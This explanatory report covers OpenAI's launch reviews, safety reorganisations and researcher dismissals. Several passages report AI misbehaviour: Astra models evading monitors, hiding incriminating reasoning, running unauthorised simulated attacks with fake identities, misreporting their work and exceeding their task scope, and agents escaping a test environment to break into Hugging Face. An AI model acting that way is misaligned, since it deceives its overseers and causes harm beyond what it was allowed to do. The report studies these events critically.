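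The same card reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there, which a cautious reviewer might have cited as a reason to delay the release. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI answered that this happened mainly when testers asked for it, and that Astra was better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it triggered about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* credited the company with disclosing the problem at launch, but objected that it was selling the model without having solved it.

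Later evidence gave some support to the critics. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had also created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results may not predict how it behaves in real use, but they show how much the decision depended on which tests the reviewers had chosen.

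### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI announced on the same day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) broke the news in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* and reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help.

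GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations. One concerned honesty about its work, and the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. The other concerned what OpenAI calls scope authorization, or whether a model stays within the task a user has given it. GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Kanchwala pointed out in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) that the Journal identified these areas but did not name the evaluations.

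Each fault makes the other worse. An agent that exceeds its instructions but reports this accurately gives the user a chance to undo the damage. If it also misreports its work, the user may not find out until something breaks.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to weigh its greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that she also said the company wanted development to be safe whether a model was still inside OpenAI or already with users.

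It is not public who made the decision. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated would have made it, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The company also has not disclosed what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the Safety and Security Committee was involved. Jain spoke for OpenAI on the matter, but that does not show she had the authority to withhold the model.

It is also unclear which of two rules the model failed, though either would have been enough to block its release. Honesty and obedience are not tracked abilities, but they matter under the framework because OpenAI may argue that a dangerous model is safe to release because it follows instructions and shows almost no deception. A model with Astra's hacking skills and worse results on both points would have undermined that argument. The company had also promised in 2025 to treat deception as a reason to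 block a launch.

### Did the reviewers stop the launch?

The case for crediting the reviewers is that OpenAI meant to launch within days or weeks, the researchers reported a problem, and the launch did not happen. The timing was also bad for OpenAI. Its annual conference for developers was the next day, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, thought the company might have announced the model there. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response.

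But the executives had reasons of their own to agree. The previous week, OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Altman had publicly backed calls for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting about AI the following day. Releasing a model known to overstep its instructions would have been very hard to defend that week, whatever the reviewers advised.

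No account of the decision mentions an executive who wanted to launch after seeing the results. It is therefore more likely that the reviewers gave advice the company accepted than that they stopped the launch themselves. Their work still mattered, because without it customers would probably have had the model in October. But we can't tell from this case what would happen if Altman disagreed with the reviewers.

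The comparison with April 2025 suggests that having measurements helped. The testers of the flattering update had only a feeling, while those who examined GPT-6.1 Astra could point to two evaluations on which its predecessor had done better. Management finds it harder to dismiss a measured decline, especially in something it has promised to treat as a reason to stop. But measurement was not enough by itself. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI released it anyway. The decline in GPT-6.1 Astra may have been more serious, or the company may have become more cautious in the 25 days between the two decisions. Press reports included no scores that would help decide between these explanations.

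Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that no private company should be making it. He pointed out that OpenAI loses money when it holds back a model and that competitors may not be as restrained. He wanted governments to assess models and decide which were safe enough to release. One reader replied that OpenAI had built the model, so only OpenAI could decide not to release it. That is true of withholding a model, but a government could still forbid a release the company wanted.

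### What OpenAI released next

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it tried to correct the faults. By mid-November it was selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work.

On 17 November, seven weeks after the decision, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the new Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of long professional tasks and cost less than a third as much to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests the company still tested for honesty.

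OpenAI again rated the new Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and this time also High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. A High rating in that category means the model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would. The rating specifically requires tighter security against theft of the model.

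The reviewers' objection had therefore delayed OpenAI's launch by about a month beyond the planned October date, and the company ended up with a better product to sell. A chief executive can accept a delay that short relatively easily. Accepting the objection would have been much harder if the faults had been in the base model and OpenAI had needed to train a new one to correct them.

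## How OpenAI reorganised its safety staff under one head

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the staff who test its models, and the advice its chief executive receives before a launch starts with them. Between 2023 and 2026 it created four teams to work on severe or long-term risks. It closed three of them, and the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that it had also closed the fourth, though OpenAI denies closing that one. By then the leads for each severe risk reported to one head of safety, who worked under an executive also responsible for research.

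### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had no say over launches and could influence OpenAI's models only through its research, which needed a lot of computing power. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, citing Fortune, reports that the team never got the promised share.

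Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. He left in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and Leike resigned at the same time. Leike explained on Twitter that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, his team had struggled to get computing power, and he thought OpenAI should work much harder to prepare for its next models. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do.

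OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, the co-founder who had taken over alignment research, followed three months later. Outsiders can't easily check the complaint about culture, but OpenAI has internal records on computing power and could have answered that complaint by publishing the figures.

Others who left that year described a wider change. Fortune (2024) reported in May that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had suggested OpenAI was sowing divisions among its teams. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people who focused on the safety of very capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized". He was already worried before the attempt to remove Altman, but he said the loss of three safety-minded directors afterwards had "sealed the deal". He acknowledged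 that he did not know what had happened behind the scenes.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, 2024 to 2026

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most work as well as people can. OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned to publish more freely. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, left soon after. According to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she was concerned about how the culture had changed since important colleagues left, and believed she could do more from outside the company.

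OpenAI formed its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to help employees and the public understand the company's stated aim of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, moved its members to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist. He left in July, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

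Neither team could delay a launch. They worked on questions that launch reviews do not cover, such as whether OpenAI was ready for what it planned to build in three years' time. Their members could keep working on these questions elsewhere in the company, but their new managers had other work for them.

### Preparedness, 2023 to 2026

Preparedness was the only one of the four teams with a fixed part in the launch review, because it ran the tests that the Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI created it in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, and moved him to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the company had recently put "all governance under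 the Safety Advisory Group". The group's chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years.

A bigger reorganisation came in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led safety systems since 2024. His work included testing for dangerous abilities.

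Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research lead. We cannot tell from the order of events whether Heidecke left because of the merger.

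On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for hacking. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining ahead of its public share offering.

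OpenAI disputed the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that each risk has its own lead, but they dispute whether those leads still belong to a team. OpenAI could settle this by naming the person who runs Preparedness, but its statement named only Jain. Even if the Financial Times is entirely right, OpenAI was still testing for catastrophic risks and reporting bad news, since it gave its first warning about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability about a week after the reported closure.

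### What a new reporting line changes

A reviewer's manager decides which of the reviewer's concerns to pass on. Since July 2026, concerns about hacking have gone from the cybersecurity lead to Jain and then to Glaese, who also oversees research and must weigh these concerns against its progress.

Many of a model's faults come from its training, so an executive in charge of both training research and safety can have them fixed early, before testers find them in the finished model. The disadvantage is that she can also settle disagreements between the two sides herself, and the chief executive may never learn of them, even if nobody has tried to hide them. Separate heads of research and safety would have to take a disagreement to someone above them both, so the chief executive would probably hear about it.

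Dividing the risks among several leads may also hide dangers that arise when those risks combine. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a new model can break into the network of an ordinary university laboratory, and the biology lead finds that the same model can explain dangerous experiments but lacks some unpublished results. Each could reasonably call the risk manageable. Someone who read both reports would realise that the model could steal the missing results, because laboratories keep them on such networks.

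A single team that tests for every severe risk is well suited to finding connections like that, and Constantin's main criticism was that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This is slightly too strong, because Jain oversees all three leads and the Safety Advisory Group receives reports on every ability tracked under the framework. But Jain has a whole department to run, and the group's members have other jobs and see the reports late, when a launch may be days away.

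Losing one person can also weaken a review, even if the procedures stay the same. After two years in charge, Heidecke would have known which earlier warnings had proved false and what product teams had promised to fix after a launch. His successor can look up the test results, but much of that knowledge was probably never written down. She also has to earn executives' trust, which takes time. An interim head is in an awkward position, because the executives whose launch she might delay will decide whether she gets the job permanently. OpenAI had stopped calling Jain interim by mid-August, which removed that problem.

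### The case for one head, and the danger

When several people share responsibility for safety, each can assume that another has dealt with a problem, as may have happened when three departments at Meta approved its chatbot rules. With one head, the board's Safety and Security Committee knows whom to question and blame. A single head can also compare risks and move testers to the most urgent one.

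The danger is that an objection stops with Jain. At Google, reviewers advised against releasing Bard, but their boss, the director of Responsible Innovation, removed the advice from the document before executives saw it. Jain could likewise drop a weak objection or, by mistake, a good one. Glaese could too, so a reviewer has to convince both of them before the objection reaches Altman through management.

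The Safety Advisory Group's records, which any employee can ask to see in summary, give some protection against this. The Safety and Security Committee also has a new member who can judge technical objections himself, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational Chinese account of events at the company. It reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee and the board of OpenAI's foundation on 9 September 2026.

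The best evidence for the new arrangement is OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, since the researchers' objection clearly reached the decision-makers. But Jain defended the decision in public, so the case doesn't show what happens when she disagrees with an objection. On balance a single head is worth having, provided that the people below her can send their own written findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board without her permission, and the right to read a summary doesn't meet that condition.

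### David Robinson's resignation

When David Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026, one of his main complaints was lack of time, which a change in reporting lines does not fix. Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team. He had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He was still advertising for an editor to join him on 10 September, according to 新智元.

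Robinson gave his reasons on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him citing the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery of more agents acting without permission. He also described an incident in which a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and a person stopped the run two and a half hours later.

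Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he did not blame individuals and described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He considered staying to fight for change, but he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company.

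OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," he said. He added that OpenAI was tightening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators, and improving its monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

Pusateri's reply is accurate but incomplete. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier and had paused some training. But withholding a model after finding a fault is also trial and error, though much safer than letting customers find the fault. Pusateri did not address Robinson's point about hiring people from industries that plan for failure.

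Some readers distrusted Robinson's motives. 爱范儿 quoted online comments that people who quit AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. If he still owns shares, he had a financial reason to keep quiet while OpenAI prepared to go public. His comparison with nuclear power is more open to challenge. Engineers know fairly well how a reactor can fail, and OpenAI would say that it learns how a chatbot fails partly by releasing it. That defence is weaker for a model that breaks into other companies' computers before its release.

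### Pressure from many employees at once

OpenAI can easily move or replace one reviewer, but it cannot replace several hundred researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. Its staff have used this leverage in open letters before. In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

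A much larger petition, Pacing the Frontier, appeared on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 within a day. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers addressed Washington because no company wanted to slow down alone while its competitors carried on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this problem.

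The petition changed what companies were willing to say. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi, and the day after the petition appeared Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. In September Pachocki said he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI paused some training later that month, but the misbehaviour of its own agents explains the pause more directly.

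By early October, the US government had not provided the tools the signers asked for. AI executives had instead signed a non-binding pledge with President Trump to introduce more safety controls. OpenAI could endorse the petition and change almost nothing itself, because the petition did not mention a particular launch or give any reviewer more authority.

OpenAI's staff got a more definite result in a dispute over political money. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future and had already given half of it. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Yildirim (2026) explains in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the fund campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation.

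In May 2026 employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links with the fund. One of them told Transformer that the meeting was tense (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, a Semafor article based on internal messages (Lovely, 2026), reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a public statement on the company's political activity on 1 June. OpenAI then said that it neither paid for nor directed the fund. Transformer was sceptical, because one of the fund's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say".

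Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that by July seven employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

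According to Semafor's headline, the employees forced Brockman to back down. Strong criticism from outside may also have contributed, but his word "distraction" suggests that the unrest among his staff mattered to him. They stopped a $25 million payment but did not recover the first $25 million, and the fund had other wealthy backers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

A reviewer who objects to a launch would find it hard to get the same help from other staff. Brockman's donation was in the news, but most employees would not know about a bad test result for an unreleased model. Even if they did, they might not side with the reviewer, since most of them backed Altman against the board in November 2023. The campaign against the donation also took about four months, while the testers of GPT-4o had about a week.

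## Reviewers dismissed by OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, and Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026. All five had urged more caution inside the company, on matters ranging from foreign spies to sexual content. OpenAI accused each of them of misconduct, and each disputed the accusation. Some of them, and some outsiders, believe OpenAI was retaliating, but the amount of evidence varies widely between cases.

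### How to test a claim of retaliation

Companies rarely admit to dismissing someone for being a critic, and an employee who has broken a serious rule would rather say he lost his job for speaking up. To judge why someone was dismissed, outsiders can look at the timing, the company's stated reason, how it treated others who did the same thing, and any documents either side has published.

Reviewers raise objections as part of their job, so nearly every dismissal of a reviewer comes soon after one. Even a gap of one week is therefore weak evidence of retaliation, though the dates are easy to check. The timing is stronger evidence when the objection was unusual, such as a letter to the board, or when managers had praised the reviewer until then.

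A company's stated reason for a dismissal is more believable if it is specific and doesn't change. An employee can answer a charge that she sent a certain file to a journalist on 3 May much more easily than a charge that she broke the company's trust. But honest companies are often vague too, because their lawyers advise them to say little about former staff and because explaining a leak in full may disclose the leaked information again.

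The best evidence of why a company dismissed a reviewer is how it treated other employees who broke the same rule. Suppose ten engineers copy work files to their home computers against the rules. The company warns nine of them and dismisses the tenth, who has spent a month arguing against a launch. Breaking the rule does not explain why only she lost her job. Companies keep disciplinary records private, so outsiders can seldom make this comparison unless a case reaches court.

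Proof of misconduct doesn't rule out retaliation, because a company might punish a critic for something it would have overlooked in a quieter colleague.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two had leaked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive five months earlier.

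Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he wrote a memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its models and research secrets. He said he sent the memo to members of the board after a security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning for sending it. His most serious claim, quoted in the blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI #8*, was that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

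The alleged leak involved a different document, which Aschenbrenner had shared with three outside researchers for comment about six months before his dismissal. It contained ideas on preparing for very capable AI. He said he had first removed anything sensitive, and that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted the Superalignment team to solve its main problem within four years, by 2027.

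thezvi concluded that, if all this was true, OpenAI had retaliated against a whistleblower and its personnel department had admitted it. He had seen no denial when he wrote. OpenAI denied it the following month, when a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security.

The memo and the alleged leak were both months old by April 2024, so the timing of the dismissal does little to support either side's account. It fits better with a third explanation, which is that OpenAI may have dismissed Aschenbrenner partly because he was on the losing side of the attempt to remove Altman. Silicon UK pointed out that his dismissal was among the first known staff changes since Altman had rejoined the board in March. Aschenbrenner said a company lawyer had questioned him about his loyalty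 and about what he was doing during the attempt to remove Altman.

Izmailov's dismissal is the closest available comparison. Nobody has reported that he wrote to the board, yet OpenAI dismissed him in the same investigation, which suggests that it was prepared to dismiss people for leaks alone. But we don't know what he shared, so he may have done something much more serious.

The only public evidence that OpenAI made the remark about the memo is Aschenbrenner's memory of a conversation. If OpenAI did make it, the remark is close to an admission, and nobody has reported anything as direct in the other four cases. The earlier warning should have left a written record. Publishing that record would show whether OpenAI punished him for writing to the directors, but not why it dismissed him months later.

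Aschenbrenner did not take part in launch reviews, but his case matters to people who do. If an employee can get a formal warning for sending the directors a memo, the directors will hear mostly what management wants them to hear.

### Ryan Beiermeister, January 2026

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, responsible for the rules on how people may use its products. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. Beiermeister opposed the plan, which became known as "adult mode". According to the Wall Street Journal, she doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers.

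OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, according to the Journal's report as summarised in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot's "adult mode" reportedly fired* (Ropek, 2026). She had been on a leave of absence, according to *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* (Landymore). "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she told the Journal. OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at the company.

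Beiermeister's objection was closer to a launch reviewer's than any the other four are known to have raised, because it concerned a particular product that OpenAI was preparing to release. The timing is suggestive, since she lost her job during the argument over that product. But it isn't known whether her colleague complained before or after she began to oppose adult mode. If the complaint came first, it can't have been a response to her opposition, although the company could still have used it as an excuse to dismiss her.

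A discrimination complaint is a more specific reason than a breach of trust, and OpenAI has good grounds for keeping the details private because they also concern the man who complained. OpenAI has not published how it handled similar complaints against other executives or whether other opponents of adult mode kept their jobs, which would help show whether the dismissal was retaliation. No document from the investigation is public either. The accusation and OpenAI's flat denial are not a sound basis for deciding the question.

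OpenAI postponed the feature, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved it indefinitely. That makes Beiermeister's objection look reasonable, and less like the complaint of someone who was difficult to work with. It doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed her, since the company could have dropped the feature for its own reasons.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The dismissals of September 2026 came two months after a serious security incident at OpenAI. On 21 July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

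The agents had exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. They also attacked accounts on other companies' services. In a 31 July letter to Altman, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice and stop the attack as it happened.

OpenAI let two outside organisations examine its internal records: METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report came out on 26 August and described how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. The investigators called their work "brief". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had asked OpenAI to release its logs. In a statement on 2 September, he called the company's response "insufficient" and said he was "deeply concerned about the limited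 scope" of the investigation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had taken steps to limit independent accountability (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*).

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a later letter by Casar and other lawmakers, who cited The New York Times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left these warnings out when it answered Casar's questions in August.

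No report identifies the two employees, and nothing connects them with the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. But their warning was an ordinary safety objection, and the executives put the release schedule first. OpenAI has since given their warning some support. In late October the company said it had replayed the incident through its new monitoring system, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who know how an attack went can design a system that catches it, so the replay makes better monitoring look more effective than it would have been in July. But it still suggests that there were many signs a monitor could have detected.

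### What Korbak, Wang and Balesni did at OpenAI

Korbak and Balesni both worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a developer can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. This monitoring fails if a model learns to hide its intentions, or if engineers design it to do more of its thinking in a form people can't read. Before they joined OpenAI, the two men were lead authors of a paper on the subject by researchers from several companies. Wang helped start that project.

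Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he helped write its safety strategy and investigated why the reasoning of its Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, so his job included answering the investigators' questions.

Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and was among the first to notice that models could detect when they were being tested. He tested OpenAI's models for misbehaviour and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could monitor.

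Wang, a former OpenAI intern, led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She was a programme manager there and helped lead the work on safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. The Pacing the Frontier petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, took its name from this term.

Tests and safety cases like theirs inform launch decisions, but nobody has reported that any of the three had the authority to approve launches or was dismissed for objecting to one. A few days before the dismissals, OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, but nobody has suggested that it punished these three for the delay. The dispute was about how freely safety staff may talk to people outside the company.

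### What OpenAI accused them of

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work". Some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

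The Journal published more details later that month. OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, used disappearing messages, Constantin reports. The chats were on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically after a set time. The company suspected the researchers of leaking its model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

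Someone passing on secrets would use disappearing messages, but many careful people use them for everything, and anyone who works on AI security has reason to be careful. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether anything was leaked. If OpenAI had a rule against discussing work in such chats, using the setting might alone have broken it, but the company has published no such rule. Conversations with someone at Redwood were not suspicious in themselves, since OpenAI had invited Redwood to examine its records only weeks before.

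The subject of the chats matters more. How OpenAI builds its models is among its most valuable secrets, and a company is entitled to dismiss people who give that away. But a model's design also affects whether anyone can read its reasoning. A researcher who asks an outside expert whether a new design would make a model impossible to monitor might be doing his job and also revealing a trade secret. Staff who work with outsiders on this problem therefore need clear rules about what they can share.

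Free Press Journal also wrote, incorrectly, that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest came on 9 October, more than a week after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them.

### The researchers' replies

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each added an explanation on X. They addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at the company.

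In a letter, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him "because of the way I communicated with METR". By his account, the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said nobody put the reason in writing or told him which conversation was the problem. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). He added that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was working out its internal policies as it went along.

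Balesni said that OpenAI told him in their last call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and replied that he had never shared any, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). His work on an agreement between companies required him to talk to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and coordinated with directors and senior executives who, as he understood it, supported the work.

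OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email, a matter unrelated to METR. She said the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, mixed with hers. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

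Her story should be the easiest to check, because there ought to be records of at least two requests to IT and a message to the executive. Dismissing her for this alone would look very harsh if those records exist and the dates match her account, but quite different if she had opened dozens of the executive's emails over several months. OpenAI holds the records and has not released them.

In the letter, the three also respond to rumours about a leak to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a secret technique behind the Astra model. They deny being the source and say they don't know who was. They argue that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard an allegation about sharing a board-level memo, but say that OpenAI never raised it with them.

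The letter is firmer about leaks than about whether the two followed OpenAI's rules. It says that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the company's policies "as they then stood", and that Balesni acted in good faith and within its norms at the time. One of them could still have broken a rule that was new or badly explained. Even if so, OpenAI could have told them to stop before dismissing them.

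### OpenAI's statement of 9 October

OpenAI replied on X the next morning that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, and that the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company also praised their work and their willingness to challenge ideas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

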